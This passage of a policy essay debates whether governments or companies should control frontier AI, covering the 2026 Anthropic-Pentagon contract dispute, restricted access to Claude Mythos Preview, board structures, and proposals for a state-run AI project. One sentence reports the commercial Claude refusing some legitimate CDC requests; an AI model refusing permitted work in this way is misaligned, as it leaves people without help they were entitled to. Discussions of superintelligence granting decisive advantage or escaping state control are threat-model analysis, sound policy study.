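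Kahn and Horowitz base their main argument on this breadth. They argue that AI is a general-purpose technology and that most of its uses will be commercial or will support the armed forces in ways unrelated to weapons. Nuclear power, by contrast, provides less than a tenth of the world's energy. They conclude that AI is not a weapon, whereas Ackerman calls it a weapon of mass destruction. Both overstate the point. A model that can plan a cyberattack is a weapon when someone uses it for that, whatever else it does. But its other uses change the effects of state control. When the government monopolised fissile material, it kept private industry out of a business that hardly existed. If it monopolised frontier AI, officials would have to decide who could go on using a tool that people already use for ordinary work in every kind of business.

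AI also differs from nuclear weapons in who built it. The government commissioned the bomb and directed the contractors, whereas private companies have built frontier AI with private money for commercial customers. Klyman and Piliero count 51 notable models from industry in 2023 and two from governments. Several participants in the Federation of American Scientists' 2026 roundtable thought that talk of a Manhattan Project hides this difference. In their view, Washington has to work with the companies, because it cannot rely on centralised secrecy or direct state control to manage a technology that is mostly being developed outside government.

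This is a sound warning about practicalities but a weak argument about who ought to decide. Private inventors developed the aeroplane, but few people would consider that a reason to let airlines certify their own aircraft.

### Release and the president's sole authority

AI companies regularly release their most capable products to the public, which has never happened with nuclear weapons. In a *Foreign Affairs* essay quoted by Gibbons, LaRoche and Panda write that nuclear weapons have "no comparable analog to the public release" of a capability that anyone can use and improve. Governments worry that nuclear weapons will be used or stolen, but the harm from a released AI product depends on what millions of people do with it. Safeguards for nuclear weapons offer no guidance on how to test a product before release or withdraw it when something goes wrong. The regulation of medicines and aircraft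 is a better precedent for that.

Gibbons sees a similarity in how much power single individuals hold. The American president has sole authority to order the use of nuclear weapons, and an aide always travels with the president carrying the "football", a briefcase for issuing the order. Heads of AI companies, such as OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei, cannot kill huge numbers of people in half an hour, she writes, but each could make decisions that eventually harm millions through the actions of others. She finds the nuclear analogy helpful insofar as it draws attention to the danger of giving one person so much responsibility.

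The comparison only partly favours state control, because the US president has sole authority to use nuclear weapons. Gibbons reports that members of Congress have proposed limits on the president's power to use them first, that most Americans are uncomfortable with sole authority, and that some other nuclear-armed countries require more than one person to agree. If the problem with Altman's or Amodei's position is that one person decides, giving the decision to a president leaves that problem in place. The president is elected, which is a real improvement, but voters cannot review a decision before it takes effect, and in the nuclear case neither can Congress or the courts.

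Sole presidential authority over the use of nuclear weapons is a poor guide to decisions about releasing AI models, even for people who accept the rest of the comparison. Its usual defence is that a president under attack may have only minutes to respond. Companies, by contrast, prepare model releases over months, and the June order already allows for early government access. That leaves time for a second opinion, and for a public body to give reasons that others can examine.

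### What 43 studies took from the nuclear precedent

Much of this criticism assumes that people use the analogy to find a policy they can copy. Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, looked at how scholars have used it. Hatz searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language work on AI and nuclear governance, screened the results and followed up their references. Hatz kept the 43 works that were mainly about AI risk or governance and drew explicitly on the nuclear record.

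Studies that compare AI with nuclear technology fall into four problem areas. Some examine the early years of a transformative technology, including the physicist Leo Szilard's attempts to keep fission research secret before anyone had built a bomb. Others cover international security and borrow Cold War ideas such as deterrence. A third group considers international institutions, for which the IAEA is both the most popular model and the most criticised. The rest deal with safety regulation within a country. They draw lessons on licensing, liability and accident reporting from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and aviation, and Hatz finds these studies quite optimistic.

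The four areas do not include state ownership of AI companies. These scholars' work on domestic policy is mostly about how governments regulate reactors and other hazardous industries, and very little of that involves taking over the firms.

Hatz's main finding is that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ. It supplies a vocabulary for thinking about dangerous rivalries and offers warnings, such as the failure of the Baruch Plan, which the Soviet Union saw as a way to preserve American dominance. It also makes bold ideas for AI easier to discuss, because serious people in the 1940s considered an equally bold one, handing the bomb to an international authority. However, nobody can test which policies mattered, because there was only one nuclear age and it cannot be rerun with different ones.

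This is a good reply to critics who think that a list of differences settles the question. But Hatz's selection rules favour it. The review left out works that discussed the analogy without engaging closely with a nuclear case, and works that made no recommendations for AI, so most of those it included were by people who already thought the precedent worth studying. And none of the three uses supports the inference from state control of the bomb to state control of AI. Arguing for the same institutions requires AI to resemble the bomb, whereas a warning from 1946 may be valuable even if it doesn't.

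### A better defence, and two rival comparisons

Defenders of state control can make a stronger reply by arguing that the differences support their case. If AI is easier to copy than a bomb, useful to more people and able to act in ways its makers did not intend, it may be the more dangerous of the two. On this argument, a government that insists on controlling a weapon that is hard to make should be at least as concerned about one that anyone can copy. Chakravorti (2026), writing in *Foreign Policy*, prefers the nuclear comparison to one with electrification, partly because of the systemic risks and inadequate institutions of the early nuclear years. A paper from OpenAI on international security suggests that the closest historical analogue may be the start of the Cold War, when a range of powerful new technologies forced governments to rethink their security. Both comparisons can hold even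 if data centres have little in common with uranium plants.

A reader might think this reply justifies urgency but not its proposed method, because whatever makes AI more alarming than nuclear weapons also makes it harder to restrict.

Panda raises the possibility that AI will have no "Hiroshima moment" and will spread as electricity, aviation and computing did, changing economies and warfare over a longer period. In that case, a government would do best to help people adopt AI and to regulate it use by use. Kahn and Horowitz favour this approach. They would adapt existing bodies, such as the US Food and Drug Administration and the International Civil Aviation Organization, and spend less effort on an IAEA for AI. Their approach suits a bank's lending model or a medical device better than a frontier model, because banks, hospitals and hackers can all use the same frontier model and no single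 sector's regulator is responsible for the model itself.

Biological research is a closer comparison on that point. A pathogen copies itself, as software can be copied, and the knowledge that leads to a vaccine may also help make a weapon. Klyman and Piliero propose that companies assess an advanced model's risks in secure facilities before deploying it, under standards like those for research that makes lethal pathogens more dangerous. They also suggest grading laboratories by the concern they raise, and separating the power to authorise a laboratory from the power to shut it down. Private and university laboratories would continue to do the work. The comparison is imperfect because a small laboratory can do dangerous biology, whereas training a frontier model takes an enormous data centre. AI should therefore be easier to supervise, at least until a model's weights leave the developer's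 control.

### The case without the bomb

Several parts of the argument for state control do not depend on the comparison with nuclear weapons. A company that releases a dangerous model does not bear most of the damage, so it is likely to accept too much risk. The same reasoning justifies public authority over dams and chemical plants. The objection to one person deciding for millions also holds without the comparison, though it applies to presidents as well as chief executives. Model weights are worth stealing, and companies may need the government's help to protect them from foreign intelligence services. Because a handful of American companies hold so much of the compute, a government that wants to impose rules on them can do so now.

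All of this supports inspection, security requirements and a power to stop releases. A state could have all three while leaving the companies in private hands, as it does with nuclear power stations. Defenders of a takeover need some reason to think that state ownership would work where rules would fail. Superintelligence might provide one if its first owner gained a lead that nobody else could close, because possession would then matter in the all-or-nothing way it does with the bomb. Kahn and Horowitz doubt that this will happen, and Rehman thinks it possible. The events of 1945 are little use in checking this forecast about AI.

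## Should company executives decide how advanced AI is used and released?

A chief executive who releases a powerful AI model makes a decision for many people who will never use it. If the model helps criminals break into hospital computers, patients bear the consequences. Those patients did not choose the executive and cannot remove one who decides badly. Executives in this position lack legitimacy, meaning a right to decide that others have reason to respect even when they disagree. This objection applies even to wise, public-spirited executives who make good decisions.

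Companies often make decisions that affect strangers. A carmaker decides how heavy its cars will be, which matters to every cyclist they might hit. Few people think it is usurping public authority, though it must follow safety laws passed by legislatures, and courts can make it pay for injuries. The objection to executives deciding is strongest where the harm could be severe and few laws address it. Engineers understand their models far better than legislators do. That is a good reason to consult them but not to let them decide alone, just as surgeons need their patients' consent despite knowing more than they do.

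### What Anthropic refused

The best-documented test came in early 2026, when Anthropic and the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, disagreed about who should set limits on military AI. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the company won a two-year Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms were looser for the military than for ordinary customers, and by January 2026 they allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis. The terms had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, and the Pentagon had granted the company a Top Secret facility clearance with those limits in place.

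In autumn 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic began to discuss putting Claude on a new military platform, GenAI.mil. The Pentagon now wanted Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". In January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, made this a general rule through an AI strategy that gave the department 180 days to add such wording to its contracts for AI services (Defense One, 2026). Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

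Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave different reasons for the company's limits on fully autonomous weapons and surveillance. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), he wrote that fully autonomous weapons might one day prove critical to national defence, but that current models were not reliable enough to select and attack targets without a human. On surveillance, he argued that the law had gaps. The government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble these scattered records into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

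The Pentagon denied wanting to do either. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement, DW reported. It objected to a supplier setting the limits. When Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, he called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers would never hold a veto over the department. Three days later, after Anthropic had refused his final demand, he declared in a post that the president and the American people would decide the future of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". The court's March *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* reproduces the post. The government then tried to cut Anthropic off from federal and military business, and courts have since disagreed about whether it acted lawfully.

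Anthropic had less power than the word "veto" suggests. The district court found that the limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or directly see how the Pentagon used the model. If officers had broken the terms, a legal dispute would have followed, but no weapon would have stopped working mid-battle.

Still, the Pentagon had some reason to worry about depending on a supplier with strong opinions. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude had refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, although Anthropic worked quickly to fix this. A quarrel also arose over the American raid that seized Nicolás Maduro, then Venezuela's president. An executive at Palantir, a defence contractor through which the military used Claude, concluded from a conversation with an Anthropic official that Anthropic disapproved of the raid, and told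 the Pentagon. Anthropic denied having objected.

### The argument from state sovereignty

Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, took the government's side on the main question in a March 2026 essay, *Anthropic and Alignment*. He starts from the view that power ultimately rests on force. Amodei had compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. If AI is that powerful, Thompson argues, a company that decides how its models may be used is building a power base that could rival the US military, and no state can tolerate that. He sees two possible outcomes, that Anthropic leaves decisions about use to Congress and the president, or that the government "either destroys Anthropic or removes Amodei".

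Noah Smith, an economics blogger and a friend of Amodei's, reached a similar conclusion that month in *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?*. He argues that a state cannot make laws or protect anyone if a private force can defeat it, which is why Americans may own guns but not nuclear bombs. If only Anthropic had an obedient superintelligence, Smith writes, Amodei would be "Emperor of Earth" whether or not he wanted to be. Smith dislikes how Hegseth behaved, but thinks AI companies must either submit to the state or try to overthrow it.

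The Takshashila Institution's *The Non-Proliferation Trap* (2026) points out that Anthropic had helped persuade people that frontier AI was dangerous enough to need controls like those on nuclear weapons. This made it easier for officials to ask why a private company should hold such a technology.

But the argument depends on a level of capability that Claude had not reached, and Thompson grants that the models of the time were obviously no match for the US military. More importantly, the Pentagon's demand would not have removed the danger that he and Smith describe. A company could accept every lawful military use of its models and still keep a superintelligence on its own servers for its own purposes. To prevent that, the state would need authority over what companies build and keep, which a change to one defence contract would not provide.

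Thompson also predicts what states will do without showing that they are right to do it. A dictatorship could use the same reasoning against a newspaper. He acknowledges this limit when he distinguishes his argument from one by Palmer Luckey, founder of the weapons company Anduril, which he also finds convincing. Luckey asks whether elected leaders or corporate executives should regulate the armed forces. He also points out that someone has to decide what counts as "autonomous" or "defensive". For example, a weapon may defend a ship that is taking part in an attack. If a contract rules out certain weapons, the supplier gains a say in how to interpret those words.

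Luckey's argument is better because it gives a reason to prefer one decision-maker to another. But it assumes that officials will obey the law and that someone can check whether they do. Astral Codex Ten's *The Pentagon Threatens Anthropic* rejects that assumption, saying that no reasonable person expects the Pentagon to comply meticulously. Even Thompson notes that the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, has interpreted surveillance law creatively. A promise to keep to "all lawful uses" is weaker when the agency making it also interprets the law, often in secret.

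Dean Ball, who had worked in the Trump administration but not on the Anthropic deal, offered a useful reply to both sides in Hyperdimensional's *Clawed*. Defence contracts often include restrictions. A manufacturer may certify a fighter jet only for certain conditions, and a telecommunications company may exclude certain countries. Ball distinguishes these from attempts to make policy, such as forbidding the air force to fly a jet above some altitude rather than warning that it is not certified to fly there. He thinks that Anthropic's terms felt more like policy, that companies probably should not set such terms, and that the military probably should not agree to them. But two administrations had agreed to them, the second after a chance to review them. If the Pentagon had changed its mind, it could have cancelled the contract and told its other contractors not to accept similar terms.

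Ball's own test gives different results for the two refusals. The refusal on autonomous weapons was largely a judgement that the product was unfit for a particular job, which its maker is well placed to make. The surveillance limit went further, because Anthropic was trying to fill a gap it saw in American privacy law. Many people would like Congress to fill that gap, but they might still wonder why a software company's terms of service should do it.

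### Refusing a customer and setting a policy

In the dispute, only Hegseth said that Anthropic had to keep selling to the Pentagon on terms it found unacceptable, when he threatened to compel it under the Defense Production Act. Amodei acknowledged the department's right to choose other contractors and repeatedly offered to help it switch. Joel Thayer, who defended the government in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), also accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he rejects the idea that a supplier of critical systems should keep control over lawful military uses.

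When a company is the only supplier, its refusal can decide a country's policy until another supplier is available. Ball wrote that, until very recently, Claude had been the only language model available for classified work, and Rosen (2026), an Oxford researcher, noted reports that the Pentagon was relying heavily on it in the war with Iran. Anthropic was not the only option for long. Elon Musk's xAI had already agreed to supply classified systems, and OpenAI announced its own deal within hours of the government's break with Anthropic.

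Several companies could also set policy together without meaning to. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three prohibited uses: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. It says several other developers generally share these prohibitions. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 100 Google employees asked their company for limits like Anthropic's. If every capable supplier insisted on the same limits, the country would have a rule on military AI that no legislature had passed, though each company had only exercised its right to turn down work.

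It is unclear how OpenAI reconciled its limits with the Pentagon's principle. Its contract permits all lawful purposes but forbids using the system to independently direct autonomous weapons where law or department policy requires human control. Wording added on 2 March excludes intentional domestic surveillance, including surveillance using purchased personal data, the example Amodei had given. Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department* reported that, according to a US official, Anthropic had turned down the same compromise. Anthropic had said the last wording it received made "virtually no progress". The Intercept (2026) found that OpenAI's shifting explanations raised more questions about how far it would go for the government.

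OpenAI formally conceded more than Anthropic but kept more practical control. It runs the model on its own cloud service, with its cleared staff involved, and has "full discretion" over the software that screens how people use the model. Anthropic had only a clause that it could not enforce. If no supplier should be able to block a military use, OpenAI's arrangement was more troubling than Anthropic's.

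The Trump White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, requires national security agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system their missions depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. This is a sensible rule for a customer, since an army should not rely on equipment that its manufacturer can switch off. OpenAI's discretion over its screening software seems hard to reconcile with this rule, unless the parties have since changed their terms.

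The memorandum says much less about which uses are acceptable. It tells agencies to respect civil liberties and the law, and gives the secretary of war 90 days to update the department's directive on autonomous weapons. The Pentagon therefore writes some of the rules for its own use of AI. OpenAI maintains that its contract fixes the standards that existed when it signed, even if the department later relaxes them. If so, a private contract can hold an elected government to a policy it has abandoned, which Hegseth said he would never accept. If OpenAI is wrong, the Pentagon can loosen the contract's limit on weapons by changing its own policy.

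### Who got Claude Mythos Preview

Smith also worries about what companies release to the public. AI agents can now carry out long tasks on their own, and he imagines an angry teenager using one to design a lethal virus and order a sample from a laboratory. He complains that companies have given such tools to the whole population with hardly any safeguards except the ones they built themselves. A month later, Anthropic withheld a model, but that decision was still made by a company.

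Claude Mythos Preview was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Anthropic said that it had already found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company published a 244-page account of the model's abilities, its first for a model it was not selling, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. Through Project Glasswing, it gave access to eleven partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The company wanted to let defenders repair their systems before attackers had similar tools.

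This was probably a better decision than selling the model to anyone who could pay. In June Anthropic expanded the programme, estimating that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. A public agency might well have used the same criterion, but it would normally have to publish it and apply it to everyone, and rejected applicants could usually challenge the decision. Organisations that Anthropic left out had no comparable rights. The Next Web's *Anthropic's Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree* summed up the company's answer to who should get such a model as "Anthropic decides". OpenAI chose broader access for users it had verified, so the two companies answered the same question of public security differently, and neither needed anyone's permission.

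The choice of launch partners also raised a possible conflict of interest. They included Amazon's cloud business, Google and Nvidia, which Ball names among Anthropic's largest investors. The choice may have an innocent explanation, since those companies run much of the world's computing and any sensible list would include them. But a public official who gave early access to a valuable security tool to investors in the official's own business would have to explain that decision to somebody.

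Foreigners had even less influence. The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* reports that European legislators were angry, and that banks were alarmed by how fast the model could expose weaknesses in their software. Sandro Gozi, a member of the European Parliament, said that Europe could not depend on private companies "or decisions taken outside Europe" to understand its own vulnerabilities. His objection to outside decisions applies to the US government as much as to Anthropic. Europeans do not elect the US president, and in June the US government cut off every foreign user of a later Mythos model. Moving the decision from a company to the US government makes it more legitimate for Americans, but hardly more legitimate for anyone else.

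Public criticism did have some effect on Anthropic. That same month, AI researchers discovered that the company had added safeguards against "distillation" (training one model on another's output) that users could not see. The researchers accused it of misleading users and concentrating power. Anthropic apologised and made the safeguards visible on 11 June, according to the Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power*. The correction was quick, but it depended on outsiders noticing the safeguards and on the company caring what they thought.

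### Boards, trusts and shareholders

Executives answer to their company's board. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must consider a stated public benefit alongside shareholders' returns, as the essay *Two Anthropics* explains. This duty protects them legally if they turn down profitable work. But it gives the public very little power over the company, because under Delaware law only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce it.

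Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is an independent body that is due to elect most of the company's board. Its trustees can support an executive who gives up revenue for safety, or help replace one who doesn't. But when Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it said the trustees would elect their own successors. Such a body can be independent of shareholders without being accountable to anyone else, so people harmed by a reckless release could not remove the trustees who approved it.

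At OpenAI, a nonprofit foundation can appoint and remove the directors of the business. Because the foundation is a charity, the attorneys general of California and Delaware supervise it, a link to public authority that Anthropic's trust lacks. They negotiated conditions before OpenAI restructured in 2025 and can hold the foundation to its charitable purpose, but they do not approve individual models.

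OpenAI has also shown that a board's legal powers may give it little control in practice. In November 2023 its directors, who then controlled the company through the nonprofit, dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and Microsoft, the main investor, offered to hire them. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board. Whether or not the dismissal was justified, employees and an investor overruled the directors, whose formal job was to protect the company's mission.

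A stock market listing mainly gives outsiders more information about a company. A listed company has to publish regular accounts and disclose serious risks to its business, and investors can sue if it misleads them. Some of this information is useful to legislators and journalists. But the law requires disclosure for the benefit of people deciding whether to buy shares, and some dangers to the public may not affect the share price. Listing also brings in shareholders who expect growth. *Two Anthropics* notes that Amodei has admitted struggling to balance the company's safety mission with commercial pressure. And because votes come with shares, spreading ownership among more people does not amount to democratic control.

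### What executives say about their own power

Altman and Amodei both disclaim the authority that critics accuse them of holding. Altman wrote that unelected company leaders should not have as much power as an elected government, according to Slashdot's *Sam Altman Answers Questions on X.com About Pentagon Deal, Threats to Anthropic*. Fox Business reported that he disliked the idea of the military using AI to spy on foreigners but said, "I don't think this is up to me to decide". He told his staff that OpenAI does not get to make operational decisions about how the military uses its technology. Amodei wrote that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions". In a CBS interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2026), he argued that Congress needed to set guardrails because the technology was outpacing the law.

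These statements may be sincere, but both men continued to make the decisions. OpenAI kept control of its screening software, and Anthropic chose the Mythos partners less than two months after Amodei had called on Congress to act. This is not necessarily hypocritical, because when no law determines who may have a dangerous model, the company that built it has to decide, and releasing it to everyone is also a decision. But neither man's views about democracy constrain him much in practice, since a commitment to obey future laws has little effect until a legislature passes them.

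### Public ownership or public law

Supporters of a government takeover can fully accept the objection to executives and conclude that the state should own the companies. The person in charge would then be an official who answers, directly or through others, to an elected president. As with nuclear weapons, this would be a small improvement for American voters, though they might not learn what the official decided. Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) contrasts the commercial incentives of companies with the risk that governments will make momentous decisions in secret, with little public approval.

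The Pentagon dispute shows why government ownership alone would not be enough. If the government had owned Anthropic in February 2026, nobody at the company could have held out against Hegseth, and it would still have been unsettled whether officials may use AI to analyse purchased records of Americans' lives. A statute on that subject would bind the Pentagon whichever company supplied the model, and it would also bind a state-owned developer. Although Thompson talks of destroying Anthropic, his position is close to this one. He shares the company's unease about surveillance and says that the answer is new laws and stronger accountable oversight.

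Ball agrees that such policy should be made by law, but he has little faith that Congress will act. He says people who want results soon now treat legislation as something for "one day" and use whatever other tool is available, which is how privacy policy ended up in a defence contract. He also warns against equating democratic control with government control. While Congress fails to act, a company's refusal can at least bring a dispute into the open, as Anthropic's did. A refusal is easiest to defend when it is public and narrow and the customer is free to go elsewhere. A company's decision about which of the world's banks and software makers may use a powerful hacking tool is much harder to justify on those terms, however carefully the company makes it.

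Smith's fear of a company with its own superintelligence remains the best reason to think that law might fail. Laws work when courts and police can compel companies to obey them. If a developer might become too powerful to compel, the state would have to establish its authority before that happened, and some people think only state ownership would be secure enough.

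## Does national security require a state-run AI programme?

People who want the US government to run frontier AI development itself, rather than regulate it, mostly argue from national security. They fear that advanced AI could give one country a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead in capability large enough for its holder to overrule all rivals. They do not trust companies to win that lead safely or to keep it. Their argument has five premises:

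1. Advanced AI may give a decisive strategic advantage to whoever develops it first.
2. Rival states, above all China, are trying to develop it.
3. Companies cannot protect their model weights from foreign intelligence services.
4. Commercial rivalry makes companies less cautious than they should be.
5. Only the state can command the secrecy, power supply and authority that the work requires.

Even if all five claims are true, a government programme might do worse than private companies under strict rules. The argument therefore also needs a reason to think the state would do the job well, and its best-known advocate admits he is not confident that it would.

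### Aschenbrenner's "Project"

Leopold Aschenbrenner made the fullest case for a state-run AI programme in June 2024 in *The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He thought it "an insane proposition" that the US government would let a San Francisco startup develop superintelligence. He expected the leading companies to merge more or less voluntarily, Congress to provide trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site. He argued that a lead of a few months might decide a war, and that China could steal the technology if the government did not protect it.

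Aschenbrenner presents a government takeover of AI mainly as a prediction, and his dates can now be checked against events. He compares it to the first weeks of Covid in 2020, when American officials played down the danger until Congress suddenly committed more than a tenth of GDP. The comparison makes a sudden takeover more plausible, but governments can act badly in a panic.

| Forecast made in 2024 | Expected date | Position in December 2026 |
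|---|---|---|
| AI outdoes people with PhDs in raw problem-solving | 2025 or 2026 | Happened by 2025 |
| The mood in Washington turns sombre | 2026 or 2027 | Happened in the first half of 2026 |
| A government project is under way | Late 2026 to 2028 | Not yet |
| AI systems automate AI research and set off an "intelligence explosion" | 2028 or 2029 | Still ahead |
| Superintelligence | By 2030 | Still ahead |

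Aschenbrenner was, if anything, cautious about the technology. OpenAI's o3 model was already beating PhD-level experts on advanced science questions when Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) wrote *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*. Aschenbrenner also guessed that the first frightening demonstration might be an AI hacking critical systems by itself, and Claude Mythos Preview came close to that in April 2026. Kannegieter (2024), an early critic, questioned the assumptions behind Aschenbrenner's expectation of human-level AI by 2027 in *AI Timelines and National Security*. Progress since then has been closer to what Aschenbrenner expected.

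His political forecast is harder to judge. Officials became alarmed roughly when he expected, but they responded with a short-lived export-control directive and an order inviting voluntary tests. He had thought the trigger for government action was fairly likely to be the discovery of Chinese spies inside the AI companies. In June, the trigger was a suspected jailbreak of a product already on sale, which Amazon's cloud business had reportedly brought to officials' attention, according to the Cairo Review. Better protection against spies would not have prevented that. However, he gave the project until 2028 to begin, so its absence now does not prove him wrong.

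### What Congress has before it

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, adopted part of this programme five months after Aschenbrenner published. The first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race for artificial general intelligence, or AGI. The Commission defined AGI as AI that equals or beats human abilities in every area of thought and would surpass the sharpest minds at every task. All twelve commissioners voted for the report.

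The Commission proposed two steps. Congress would let the executive branch sign large multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies, and would provide the money. It would also direct the defence secretary to give AI supplies a "DX rating", the highest priority in the system that puts government orders ahead of other customers'. Neither step would transfer a company to the state or deal with spies or safety. The proposal borrowed the Manhattan Project's name, spending and reliance on contractors, but included no equivalent of General Leslie Groves, who directed that project.

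A draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, refers to "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for artificial superintelligence. The Cairo Review interprets this as an early sign of contingency planning. Blackburn's office announced the draft, called the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, in March 2026 as a way to protect children, creators, conservatives and communities. Neither the announcement, *Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, nor the office's *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section* mentions nationalisation.

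The same words appear in an earlier bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced in the Senate that September. The bill would set up an Energy Department programme to test models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers would have to take part and hand over code, training data or weights on request. A company that released such a model without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. If superintelligence seemed likely to arise, the programme would develop options for Congress, including nationalisation.

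The options in the Hawley-Blumenthal clause are meant for "preventing or managing" superintelligence, whereas the Commission wanted to reach it first. A government that took over the companies to stop them would need quite different plans from one that took them over to win, even though both might call the result a national project. The clause is also much more modest than its wording suggests, since it would only tell officials to study the matter.

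### How strong are the premises?

The claim that AI may give a decisive advantage had more support by the end of 2026 than when Aschenbrenner wrote. The Cairo Review cites reports that the National Security Agency was using Anthropic's Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks, and mentions a June essay in which Anthropic described models coming closer to improving themselves without human help. If a model could do most of the work of building its successor, a small lead might grow quickly, because the leading country would be using better models to build the next ones.

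But a better model does not automatically give its owner power over other governments. Barnett and Scher treat turning a lead in capability into a decisive advantage as a separate task for a US project, alongside keeping the lead and avoiding war. China and Russia would still have nuclear weapons, and would have strong reasons to act before the advantage became complete. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks a government would need a plan for using its advantage without resorting to violence, taking away its adversaries' sovereignty or provoking retaliation, and warns that this may be impossible. The evidence therefore supports the claim that a lead in AI may give a state a decisive advantage. That possibility is enough to justify preparing for it, but does not settle what a president should do with the lead.

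Rival states are pursuing advanced AI. The Commission says that China subsidises AI, along with other industries, in the hope of dominating them. There is less evidence that Beijing is running a secret crash programme for superintelligence. The Cairo Review describes China's policy as an attempt to spread AI through industry, services and government. It also warns that American talk of denying China the technology could persuade Beijing that US companies already belong to a national security project. China does want excellent AI, but the case for an AI Manhattan Project depends on the stronger claim that China is racing for decisive power, as people wrongly feared Germany was in 1942.

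Aschenbrenner argues that commercial rivalry can prevent a careful company from giving up some of its lead to work on safety, because its competitors may not slow down. The record of 2026 is mixed. Anthropic held back Mythos Preview, but two months later it put a model from the same family on general sale. Even if competition makes companies careless, a rule that applied to all of them would remove much of the competitive disadvantage of being careful. A state programme would also remove it, but might replace commercial rivalry with military rivalry.

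The claim that only the state can command what an advanced AI programme needs is weak on power supply. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 as a private company. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, estimated that by 2030 a single training run could need 5 gigawatts and tens of millions of H100-class chips, after hundreds of billions of dollars of investment. Few companies could manage that, but the government could help those few with permits and priority orders. The claim is much stronger on authority, since only a state can legitimately negotiate a treaty or defend a data centre against a missile. Aschenbrenner rejects regulation because he thinks years of careful evaluation will be useless in a crisis that changes every week. But the June directive, though crude, showed that officials can act quickly without running the company.

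### How a national project might be built

The most ambitious design is a merger, which Aschenbrenner envisages as a joint venture between the AI developers, the big cloud providers and the government. The Pentagon would deal with it much as it deals with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. He does not say who would lead it, though he suggests that Congress should be involved and the Senate should confirm the key officials. The president would presumably choose the head and could replace them. Aschenbrenner concedes that this would leave far more in private hands than the United States has ever allowed with nuclear weapons, where companies make components but never possess a finished bomb.

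The government could also favour a single contractor, giving it classified work, guarded sites and priority access to chips and electricity while its competitors continued with commercial products. The department funding the project would set its goals, and the company's chief executive would run it day to day. This design would be the quickest to set up because it would require no mergers. It would also make one executive more powerful than any is now, and after the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, companies might reasonably suspect that the contract would go to the company that objected least.

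A government monopoly on compute would instead take away everyone else's means of competing. Hastings-Woodhouse describes how the president might use the Defense Production Act to control the distribution of computing resources, so that nobody outside the government's project could carry out a frontier training run. The companies would keep their owners and their other business. It is contested whether the Act allows this without approval from Congress or the courts. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that a board of technical experts oversee such a project, with power from Congress to approve or block new training runs and any expansion of what the models are allowed to do. The failed May-Johnson bill of 1945 would have relied on experts in a similar way.

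Belfield proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies. It would begin with an agreed pilot project, grow only as the pilot justified more investment, then absorb the remaining frontier projects and finally seek agreements with adversaries. The partners would train the largest models at a few heavily secured sites. The United States would lead, and allies would join partly to get access to scarce advanced chips. Belfield argues that the partnership could be more legitimate and less threatening than a purely American project or one led by a technology giant. He expects such institutions to take years or decades to build, so the proposal offers little to anyone who thinks superintelligence will arrive by 2030.

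Aschenbrenner also wants to involve allies, including Britain because of Google DeepMind, and Japan and South Korea because of their role in making chips. His model is the Quebec Agreement, a secret pact in which Roosevelt and Churchill pooled their work on the atomic bomb and promised not to use it against others without each other's consent. The agreement is a poor precedent because Congress unknowingly broke it in 1946. An ally that gave its best researchers to an American project would want a treaty ratified by the Senate.

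### The Genesis Mission

The United States already has a government AI programme, the Genesis Mission. President Trump's executive order of 24 November 2025, *Launching the Genesis Mission*, called for a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition" to the Manhattan Project. The Energy Department is to connect its supercomputers, the government's scientific data and automated laboratories in a single platform, where researchers can train scientific models and have AI agents run experiments. The president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, leads the mission overall, and the energy secretary carries it out.

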